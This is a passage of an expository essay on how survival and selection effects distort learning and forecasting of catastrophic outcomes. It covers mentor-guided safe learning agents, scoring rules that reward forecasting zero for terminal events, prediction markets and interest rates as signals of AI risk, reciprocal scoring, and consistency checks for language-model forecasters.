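(chance of losing ÷ chance of winning)^B

The table compares two such machines for a player who starts with a budget of 2. The steady one wins 20% of plays and loses 5%, for an average gain of 0.15 a play. The volatile one wins 60% and loses 40%, for an average gain of 0.20. The last column averages over all players, including those who are ruined.

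| Strategy | Chance of ruin | Long-run gain per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always play the steady machine | 6% | 0.14 |
| Always play the volatile machine | 44% | 0.11 |
| Play the steady machine until the budget is large, then switch | About 6% | 0.19 |

The third strategy is the best of these, but it requires knowing which machine is which. A player who doesn't know can divide the budget between the machines and stop using each one when its share runs out. With one unit for each, the player is ruined only if both shares run out, which has a probability of 1/4 × 2/3, or about 17%. Riou and colleagues prove that no strategy can improve on this approach for some sets of machines without doing worse for others. They also give a strategy that starts this way and explores more freely as the budget grows. In this example, it would gain about 0.17 a round in the long run.

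However, every strategy earns less than some other strategy on some set of machines, and the gap grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In ordinary bandit problems, a good strategy falls short of the best possible total by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

Unlike AIXI's cliff, the survival bandit lets the player see the budget shrink and limits the loss from any single play to one unit, which makes caution possible. An agent that faces sudden death from full health gets no such warning and needs some other source of information.

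### Asking for help

An agent that can be destroyed could learn what is dangerous from a mentor who already knows. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that explores only by sometimes letting a mentor choose its actions, which it does more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. But it has to start with a list of hypotheses that includes the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and the full Bayesian calculation it needs over that list would be impractical in most realistic settings.

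Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without the Bayesian calculation. In each of T rounds, their agent sees an input, such as a patient's scan, and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who demonstrates what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, provided that none has happened already. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities:

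m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T

The agent never observes these probabilities. This restriction is meant to match real life, where people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. The agent therefore learns only from the mentor, not from its own survival, so a record without catastrophes cannot mislead it.

The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's own. Most learning theory adds up losses and requires only that the average loss per round approach zero, which isn't enough to prevent catastrophe. Suppose there are T rounds, each with a risk of 1 divided by the square root of T. Over 10,000 rounds, that is a 1% risk each time, and the chance of surviving them all is about 2 in 10^44. As T grows, the average risk approaches zero but catastrophe becomes almost certain. Plaut and his coauthors therefore require the total regret to approach zero.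 They also require the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero, so that it becomes self-sufficient.

To learn from the mentor's advice, the agent must be able to apply it to new cases. The paper assumes *local generalization*, which means that advice for one input is nearly as good for a similar one. If x is the current input and x′ an earlier one, then following the mentor's advice for x′ changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most

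L × (distance between x and x′)

where L is a fixed number. The agent does not need to know L.

### When asking is not enough

These assumptions alone do not make the agent safe. Plaut and his coauthors prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, then in the worst case the agent's regret approaches 1. This means that the mentor could certainly avoid catastrophe, while the agent will almost certainly cause one. The result holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

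The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and advice about one section doesn't help with the others. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. The agent gets no advice about at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess in about 90% of rounds, and about half of its guesses are wrong. The average wrong guess carries a 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. With about 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000.

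The mentor's behavior in this example is extremely complicated, with a separate arbitrary rule for each section. The positive theorem rules this out. It requires the agent to know in advance a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and that set must be simple in one of two senses:

- It has a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs for which the set contains a policy matching every possible combination of two answers. In this case, the inputs must also be somewhat unpredictable, so that an adversary can't concentrate them on a few hard cases.
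- It has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure that limits how many mistakes a learner need make even if an adversary chooses each input after seeing its previous answers.

Under either condition, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking the mentor both approach zero. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and follows one picked at random according to those weights. Occasionally, at random, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer, which keeps mistakes rare. It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. Local generalization limits the harm from following advice about a similar case, so each remaining mistake does little harm. The number of mistakes multiplied by the harm from each then approaches zero.

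### Irreversible changes

In the 2024 model, the agent's only aim is to avoid catastrophe. That work left open whether an agent could also earn high rewards when its actions permanently changed its situation and it had only one attempt. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper, answers this question.

A problem called "Heaven or Hell" illustrates the difficulty. An agent faces two untried actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and nothing indicates which is which, so the agent can only guess without outside help. Some standard performance measures would hide the mistake of choosing Hell, because they compare the agent only with what was still possible after that choice. The new paper instead compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned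 from the same starting point.

The proof has three steps. The first starts with an ordinary learning algorithm that sees the correct answer every time, and converts it into one that sees the answer only when it asks. The second adds the rule of asking in unfamiliar situations, which produces an algorithm that avoids catastrophe. The third shows that the same algorithm also earns high rewards. If its total regret for avoiding catastrophe is at most R, its shortfall in reward over T steps is at most

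(T + 1) × R

This is because the agent's actions rarely take it anywhere the mentor's would not have. If R approaches zero as T grows, so does the average shortfall per step.

The final theorem guarantees that the agent's average shortfall and the share of steps on which it asks a question both approach zero, even if it never sees the same state twice. But they may shrink very slowly, roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)) if it takes n numbers to describe a state. The table shows this expression for two values of T. The expression leaves out constants and logarithms, so it indicates only how fast the guarantees improve.

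| Numbers needed to describe a situation (n) | One million steps | One billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

With 100 numbers, the agent might still need help on nine out of ten steps after a billion steps. The paper says its algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggests giving the agent examples at the start so that it has less to ask about.

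### What the assumptions mean in practice

A suitable mentor might be a surgeon who supervises a surgical robot, or a backup driver in an automated car. The mentor has to answer before the agent acts, which may be difficult at high speed. The mentor also has to be safe, since the theorems guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can provide a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the system. But a clean record cannot fully establish that a mentor is almost always safe, for the same reason that 25 of the 525 survivors in the first example were wrong to feel safe. Some of the evidence has to come from understanding why the mentor's choices are safe.

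Local generalization requires a good measure of similarity. The 2025 paper gives the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimeters wide, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped sharply at 3 millimeters, however, a measure based on size alone would treat two very different cases as nearly the same. The agent must measure perfectly how far each new case is from those it has asked about, though it does not need a complete description of what makes cases similar. That amounts to recognizing every unfamiliar situation, which the paper describes as a major open problem. Without this assumption or some replacement for it, catastrophe is unavoidable in the worst case, even when the mentor's policy is simple.

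The designers must also supply a set of policies that includes the mentor's. That might be possible if the mentor is a doctor who follows a short checklist, but much harder if the doctor relies on years of experience. The agent must also observe everything relevant about its situation. A surgical robot that could not detect internal bleeding would violate this assumption, since two patients who looked identical to it might need different treatment.

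### Acting without a mentor

An agent without a mentor may still be able to do nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that chooses in each round between following an existing policy and abstaining. Abstaining always gives a reward of zero. Following the policy gives a reward of at most 1, but the possible loss is unlimited. The policy is known to work in familiar situations, and its reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar.

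Caution is provably necessary. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough that the average distance from familiar inputs is infinite, an agent that always follows the policy in the first round can have an infinite expected loss from that round alone. Many standard bandit algorithms behave this way because they begin by trying every option once.

Suppose an agent faces T rounds, and every input is at a distance T from the familiar ones. The policy might earn a reward of 1 on these inputs, or it might cause a loss that grows with T, and the agent can find out only by trying it. Trying it risks a loss roughly proportional to T in a single round, while always abstaining may give up a reward of 1 in every round. No algorithm, however cautious, can therefore guarantee that the average loss per round approaches zero.

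Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that succeeds when inputs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. It follows the policy only near familiar inputs, and abstains wherever earlier results show that the policy does harm. The agent can thus use small losses to predict larger ones nearby. But the method works best when a few numbers can describe a situation, and it depends on abstaining being safe. A car in fast traffic can't always stop safely. Abstaining also doesn't reveal what would have happened otherwise, so an agent that always abstains can build up a long record without harm while learning nothing about the risk of acting.

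## Scoring forecasts of an event that would stop the scoring

Unlike a learning agent, whose own actions can destroy it, a forecaster only has to state a probability. The third question about a clean record is whether the scoring rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. A well-designed score does this for most events. But a terminal outcome would stop the scoring, so forecasts of it are scored only if it doesn't happen, and the best score goes to whoever said it was impossible.

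### How a score can reward honesty

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Some rules that look sensible reward exaggeration. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of paying a forecaster the probability she assigned to whatever happens. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance of rain. Her expected payment is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if she reports 70%, but 0.70 if she reports 100%.

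Under a *proper* scoring rule, nobody can expect to do better than by stating their true probability. The rule is *strictly proper* if every other statement does worse. The best-known example is the Brier score, where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

(p − x)²

Lower scores are better. If the forecaster believes that the event has probability q, the expected score is

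q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the one before it is smallest when p equals q.

### Losing one branch

Now suppose that the event would end the evaluation process. If it happens, nobody computes a score, so the first term on the left disappears and the forecaster can expect

(1 − q)p²

This is smallest when p is zero, for any q below 1. Someone who thinks extinction is 90% likely and someone who thinks it is 1% likely both get their best score by saying zero.

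The organizers might try to repair the rule by announcing a fixed score, c, for any forecast the event prevents them from scoring. The expected score is then qc + (1 − q)p², where q is the probability of the event and p is the forecast. The forecast doesn't affect qc, so zero is still the best report, even if c is the worst possible score. To work, a penalty would have to vary with the forecast, and the forecaster would have to care about it. Christopher King's coin game met both conditions, because a friend collected the reward even if the forecaster died.

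A different proper scoring rule would not help. Someone who is certain that the event won't happen expects to receive the no-event score, and under a strictly proper rule, that person must score best by reporting a probability of zero. So a forecast of zero always gets the best no-event score.

Many catastrophes would leave some chance that the scoring continues. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, describe what happens when an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome. The best report is then the true probability of each outcome times its weight, rescaled so that the total is 1. If the scoring has a chance s of surviving the event, and always continues without it, the best report is

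sq ÷ (sq + 1 − q)

This is the probability of the event given that someone will be there to score it. For an event with a true probability of 10.5%, the formula gives these results:

| Chance that the scoring survives the event | Best report |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 0% | 0% |

### Year one in the thousand worlds

In the thousand-world example, the correct forecast for year one is 10.5%, the average of the two yearly risks. About 105 worlds end that year. In each of the other 895, the honest forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.011, and a rival who forecast 0% gets a perfect 0.

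| Forecast for year one | Score in each of the 895 surviving worlds | Average if someone could score all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.105 |
| 10.5% | 0.011 | 0.094 |
| 20% | 0.040 | 0.103 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The honest forecast comes first in the last column, which includes every world, so the rule itself is sound, although no inhabitant ever sees that column.

After ten years, 506 worlds remain. An honest forecaster who lowered the estimate each year, as Bayes' rule requires, has an average score of about 0.005, while the rival who forecast zero every year has a perfect score in all 506.

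That record supports the rival's view, but only weakly. If the risk were zero, a world would be certain to last ten years, while the honest forecaster gave it a 50.6% chance. By Bayes' rule, surviving therefore only about doubles the odds that the rival is right. Someone who started with odds of 100 to one against a zero risk should still think it very unlikely, but a ranking by score puts the rival first whatever the starting odds.

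Forecasters often have little incentive to lie. Someone who believes extinction has a 1% chance loses only 0.0001 on the Brier score by reporting 1% instead of zero, and the forecasters on Metaculus's extinction question did collectively report 1%. But even if everyone is honest, a ranking can favor people who report zero.

### Track records and training

Suppose an agency promotes the advisers with the best records at forecasting events that would destroy the agency. Some advisers sincerely believe the risk is zero, and others that it is 10%. Every year the agency survives, the first group scores better. The agency gradually fills with people who see no danger, and it never gets a result that would reverse the trend.

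Mixing in ordinary questions weakens this effect. On a list of 100 questions, the honest forecast of 10.5% raises an adviser's average score by only about 0.0001, which luck on the other 99 would easily outweigh. The agency would then be choosing people who are good at ordinary questions, without knowing whether they are also good at terminal ones.

Developers can train a language model to forecast by asking it questions that have already resolved and adjusting it to improve its score. A question about a terminal outcome can only have resolved "no", so each one pushes the model's estimate down. If each adjustment cut the estimate by a tenth, an estimate of 10.5% would fall to 3.7% after ten questions and to 0.05% after 50. The training can keep pushing the estimate toward zero, whereas the historian's estimate, which also falls with each survived year, levels off at 1%, the risk in the safer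 worlds.

What a real model learns from one question can affect its answers to others. Learning about wars and epidemics, which do sometimes happen, might keep its estimates of worse disasters up. But it might also learn that questions containing the word "extinction" always resolve "no". Leaving those questions out of the training would stop them from lowering the model's estimates, but developers would still have no outcomes to check its answers against. They would need methods that don't depend on the real outcome, such as reciprocal scoring (rewarding forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers), consistency checks or simulated worlds.

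### When only disasters get a score

People often do the opposite and judge forecasters only after a disaster. A 2009 earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. In 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison for manslaughter, in a case about their failure to warn the public. The scientists won their appeal, and the official's sentence fell to two years.

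If forecasters expect a score only when the event happens, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)², and the best report is 100%. Lerch and colleagues call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. They demonstrated it with 10,000 simulated observations. An ideal forecaster made the best possible prediction each time, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to each of those predictions. Over all the observations, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the ideal forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Over the largest 5%, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 compared with 2.12 for the ideal forecaster.

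The dilemma is worst when events are hard to predict. If the signal is strong enough, the ideal forecaster scores best even on the extreme cases alone.

Lerch and colleagues recommend proper scoring rules that emphasize extreme values but still count the occasions when nothing extreme happened. The ideal forecaster again ranked first under these rules. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, suggests grouping cases by forecast rather than by outcome. Supermarket items that sold no units on a given day will always look overpredicted, because no forecast can be below zero. A fair test is to take all the items with a forecast of, say, five sales and check whether they sold five on average.

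Neither remedy works for a terminal outcome, because both require the cases in which the event happened. Someone who could collect all the surviving year-one forecasts of 10.5% from the thousand worlds would find 895 forecasts and no catastrophes. The forecasters would look far too pessimistic even though their forecasts were exactly right.

### Questions that resolve early

Forecasting websites also have a selection effect that makes forecasters look too optimistic about disasters. Suppose 100 questions each ask whether a different disaster will happen within ten years, and forecasters correctly give each one a 10% chance, spread evenly over the decade. After one year, about one disaster has happened. That question has resolved "yes", but none of the others can resolve "no" for another nine years. Anyone who checked only the resolved questions would find that every disaster forecast at 10%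 had happened.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, tested this with 100,000 simulated events and a forecaster who knew every probability exactly. The forecasts looked too low at every date except the last, when all the deadlines had passed. Lehmann then examined 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions, collected in August 2024. Only 35 of the questions had deadlines after that date, but including them still raised the apparent frequency of events at a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points.

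The fix is to score only questions whose deadlines have passed, as Metaculus does in its public track record. Lehmann warns that people or models that learn from uncorrected feedback will make worse forecasts.

Waiting for the deadline does not solve the problem of terminal outcomes. When the deadline for Metaculus's extinction question arrives in 2100, the site will record either a "no" or nothing. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) deals with an easier case, in which observation stops on a date fixed in advance, whereas a terminal outcome ends observation when it occurs. If evaluators reach the fixed date without seeing the event, they know that it hasn't happened yet.

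### Rewards that come sooner

Early resolution can also change what forecasters say. Some platforms average a forecaster's daily Brier scores over the days that a question stays open. In a scenario from *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of that period and no chance afterwards. If it doesn't happen, forecasters can say zero for the whole second half and collect perfect scores, which halves the penalty for their earlier forecasts. Their best first-half forecast is therefore

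0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × ½) = 75%

The paper considers whether such a flaw could explain why the "superforecasters" won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency, and concludes that they would have won anyway. Their median forecast was 35% to 72% more accurate than any other team's, and the flaw might account for 10% to 20%.

Impatience can distort forecasts even when the rule is proper. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, imagine that Alice and Bob are playing a best-of-three series and Alice has won the first game. If the players are evenly matched, she has a 50% chance of winning the series in the second game and a 25% chance of winning it in the third, or 75% in all. Bob can win only in the third. Suppose a forecaster values a reward after the second game 20% more than the same reward after the third. The forecaster then gives extra weight to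 the case in which Alice wins early, and the best report rises to

(0.75 + 0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (1 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 77%

Hoga and Lehmann looked for this effect in real forecasts on Metaculus. They sorted questions by hand and compared 775 that had a scheduled answer, such as an election result, to 798 about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. They compared the two kinds of forecast within each of 202 active users to rule out differences between forecasters, and weighted the data to balance the topics.

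Forecasts of scheduled events were close to calibrated, while forecasts of unscheduled ones were too high. When forecasters said 25%, scheduled events happened 23.2% of the time and unscheduled ones 17.1%. According to the fitted model, unscheduled events that happened 70% of the time received an average forecast of about 79%.

The study was observational, so the result might instead come from people misjudging sudden events. But in a small set of questions about whether something would *not* happen, Hoga and Lehmann found that forecasts were too low, which the incentive would explain and a general tendency to expect sudden events would not. Half of the forecasts they studied looked less than four months ahead, and they suspect that the effect is larger for long-term questions.

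They consider four remedies. A platform could increase later rewards to offset impatience, pay everyone on a fixed date, offer no rewards, or correct the forecasts afterwards. They prefer paying on a fixed date, though all four remedies have drawbacks.

Impatience should not raise forecasts of extinction, because an early "yes" would reward nobody. The same website could therefore overstate the risk of disasters that people would survive and understate the risk of terminal ones. Anyone who compared the two would then think terminal outcomes were a smaller share of disasters than the forecasters believed.

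### Betting on the end of the world

Rewarding forecasters with money has the same problem as rewarding them with points. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A contract on extinction could pay only when nobody was left to collect, so a trader who bets against extinction can never lose that bet to a living person.

*Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* argues that this also distorts the prices of related contracts. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a die shows four, five or six, but a roll of one cancels all bets and returns the money. The contract is worth 60 cents instead of 50, because three of the five remaining rolls win. If extinction cancels bets in the same way, every contract's price reflects the chance of the event *given that humanity survives*, which is zero for a contract on extinction itself.

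The distortion is usually small. In one of the essay's examples, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cut the year's risk of extinction from 3% to 0.2% by delaying advanced AI. This would raise the price of a contract on an invasion from 9 cents to about 9.27 cents. The essay concedes that extinction would not really refund traders, who have to pay for their contracts in advance.

Two people can still bet on the end of the world if the optimist pays first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to destroy humanity. Caplan paid $100 at once, as he explains in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date.

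Suppose a person values a dollar in 2030 as much as a dollar in 2017, provided the world still exists. Receiving $100 and repaying $200 with probability 1 − q then breaks even when

100 = 200 × (1 − q)

so q is 50%. If the person discounts later money by 2% a year for other reasons, the break-even chance of extinction is about 35%.

But both men could have used ordinary financial markets instead. Caplan's $100 would double in 13 years at a real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate of about 5.5%. If everyone died, a bond would be as worthless as Yudkowsky's promise, so the chance of extinction doesn't affect which is the better investment. Caplan therefore describes the wager as mainly a bet that real rates would stay below 5.5%. Likewise, if Yudkowsky could have borrowed at less than 5.5%, a loan would have been cheaper for him however likely he thought extinction was. So the bet doesn't measure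 how much the two disagree, although it shows that they do.

Caplan (2026) reports a second wager, with Greg Colbourn, in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. Caplan paid $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists at the start of 2030. Doubling the money in less than four years requires a real return of at least 19% a year, well above the rate on most loans.

The optimist also has to trust the pessimist to pay. Collateral would solve this, but a commenter on another wager, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, pointed out that a pessimist who must lock up $2,000 to receive $1,000 has less to spend before the end than someone who never made the bet.

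### Tickets to a refuge

In *Refuge Markets*, Robin Hanson proposes trading something that would keep its value until shortly before a catastrophe, such as tickets to a shelter in a mine with years of food and a permanent staff. Each ticket would give its holder the right to stay there during a particular period. People should pay more for a ticket as a disaster becomes more likely.

Ticket prices would also depend on interest rates and on how rich people were. In *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson therefore suggests building near each refuge an equally plain resort that offers little protection. The number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket would then indicate the risk of disaster. Some tickets could be valid only if a government had adopted a certain policy, such as artificially cooling the climate. Comparing their prices with those of tickets valid only without it would show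 whether traders thought the policy made disaster more likely.

Suppose a week at the resort costs $500 and a week in the refuge costs $1,500. Buyers value their survival at $2 million, and in a disaster that would otherwise kill them, the refuge would save half of its occupants. The extra $1,000 then implies a weekly risk of

1,000 ÷ (0.5 × 2,000,000) = 0.1%

If the refuge would save only a tenth of its occupants, the same prices imply a risk of 0.5%. Changes in the price are therefore easier to interpret than its level. If the refuge would save nobody, as with vacuum decay, the ticket is worth no more than a stay at the resort, however great the danger.

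Hanson estimates that a $2 million shelter could hold 36 people for four years, so the scheme need not be very expensive. One reader objected that in a crisis the people in power would confiscate the tickets. Hanson argues that prices remain useful as long as the refuge has a substantial chance of honoring its tickets, and that this chance does not depend much on the policy in question. *Futarchy xrisks and near misses* argues that a deeper problem is that people are irrational about such risks and the market can do little to discipline them.

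### What interest rates could reveal

Ordinary financial assets become worthless if everyone dies, which limits what we can learn from their prices. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) shows that we can't learn the chance of extinction before a given date by comparing two assets that both pay out on that date. Suppose one asset pays $100 in 2040, and another pays $100 in 2040 if a coin lands heads. A 10% chance of extinction before 2040 lowers the value of both by a tenth, so the second is still worth half as much as the first.

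A comparison between money now and money later can reveal more. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect to die soon have little reason to save. With less money available to lend, real interest rates should rise. People who expect to be much richer also have less reason to save, so rapid economic growth should raise rates too. The standard formula is

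r = ρ + σg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, including for the chance of death, g is the expected growth rate, and σ measures how much people want to keep their spending steady over time.

With σ at 1, ρ at 1% and growth at 2%, the interest rate is 3%. An extra 5% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to about 8%, and growth of 30% would raise it to 31%. In an earlier version of the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that the 30-year real rate in the United States was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. They concluded that either transformative AI was not close or markets were badly wrong.

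A low interest rate can rule out only a large risk that investors take seriously. A 1% chance of extinction by 2100 would raise the rate by little more than a hundredth of a percentage point, too little to detect. The link between extinction risk and interest rates is also mostly theoretical. The best evidence Chow and his coauthors found is about individuals. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. A disaster that left survivors could even lower rates, because people would save to prepare for it.

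Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. If those releases had mainly made investors more afraid of extinction, yields should have risen.

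In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release corresponds to a drop of about 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Extreme outcomes include both extinction and an abundance so great that money no longer matters, and the model cannot separate the two. A drop of about 0.05 percentage points in expected yearly growth would explain the same decline in yields. A shift of wealth toward rich households that save more might also explain it, as might a belief that AI will improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that they cannot distinguish among these explanations with their data.

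## Judging catastrophe forecasts without the outcome

Nobody could score a forecast of extinction that came true, so researchers have looked for other things to score. They can check how well a forecaster predicts what other forecasters will say, whether a set of forecasts contradicts itself, or how accurate a forecaster is about simulated worlds. Each substitute needs some assumption to connect it to the real risk.

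### Predicting other forecasters

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed dividing forecasters with good track records into separate groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If a person's forecast is p and the other group's median is m, the penalty is

(p − m)²

Because this formula doesn't use the outcome, the organizers can pay everyone as soon as the forecasts are in, and a forecast of zero has no built-in advantage. People who expect the other group to search hard for the truth should do best by searching hard for it themselves.

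But forecasters can agree without doing any research. Karger and his coauthors imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modeling, and in each case nobody could gain by being the only one to change their answer. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modeling, and everyone who does it reaches the same number, they can win only by doing it too.

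Forecasters also have a reason to sound optimistic if they think the other group is too optimistic, and to ignore any private information they have. Large teams reduce the second problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Friends on opposite teams could agree on their answers in advance, so the organizers have to keep the teams anonymous.

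To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases. One group competed for prizes based on the outcomes. A second, the reciprocal group, competed to match the forecasts of 17 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier tournaments. A control group had no incentive to be accurate. The median error was −0.53 for the group scored on outcomes, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group, on a scale where lower is better and one unit is the control group's standard deviation. On a second measure, based on each person's full range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the group scored on outcomes.

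This is good evidence that people will work to match a skilled panel, but the panel was competing for prizes based on real outcomes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, describes the setup as closer to proxy scoring, in which a trusted estimate stands in for the truth. When the outcome is terminal, nobody can score the panel's forecasts against it either.

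In a second study, in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how many lives each of 13 policies would save. The teams did not communicate, yet they ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Later research was consistent with some of the rankings, such as the small benefit of banning large gatherings, but gave less support to the forecasters' top single policy, a strict three-week stay-at-home order.

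The forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but the actual figure was almost 379,000. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, but the actual figure was almost 317,000 in the first nine months alone. Reciprocal scoring could not penalize this error, because both teams made it. If the other team's median was near 280,000, the scoring would have penalized someone who correctly predicted 379,000 for being about 99,000 too high.

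The same could happen with extinction. In the thousand-world example, two panels that both forecast 0% for year one would score perfectly, just as two panels that both forecast the correct 10.5% would.

### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) used reciprocal scoring in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and related subjects. They revised their forecasts over four stages, working partly in teams, and could win prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. For dates after 2030, they gave their own forecasts and predicted what the experts and superforecasters would forecast. The reciprocal score depended on the predictions about others, so it did not directly reward participants' own forecasts.

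The widest gap was over AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about one-eighth as much.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either side's mind. They suggest that when people face little risk of embarrassing feedback, they look for evidence that confirms their views. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

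The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who were better at predicting other participants' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. This would favor the lower estimates if skill at predicting people carried over to predicting extinction. But superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts. Also, anyone who assumes that others share their views will score badly if their view is far from the median, whether or not it is correct.

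By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports nearly identical accuracy for superforecasters and for experts within their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could explain. Superforecasters and experts both easily beat a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters could not beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. A short period without such events favors that rule even when the events would not have destroyed the evaluation process.

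On AI, both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension | 43.5% | 20.1% |
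| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts' advantage on these questions does not settle the dispute over extinction, because across all the resolved questions FRI found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Outsiders would have some reason to favor one side if the most accurate forecasters had clustered there, but so far those forecasters have not.

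### Forecasts that contradict each other

One participant in the tournament recalled people who thought an event was more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050. We can tell this is a mistake without waiting for either date. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses mistakes of this kind to evaluate AI models. Its system generates sets of logically related questions, gives the model each one separately and checks the answers against ten rules of probability.

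Suppose a model gives each of two candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election. By those forecasts, a contract that pays $1 if the first candidate wins is worth 60 cents, and so is a similar contract on the second. A trader who sells both contracts at that price collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, making at least 20 cents whoever wins. Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee in a somewhat more elaborate market. In that market, a contradiction of a given size guarantees more profit when the probabilities are close to 0% or 100%, as they often are for catastrophes.

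The rules also apply to extinction. If a model gives a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2070 and a 4% chance of extinction if that happens, it must give extinction a probability of at least

0.5 × 4% = 2%

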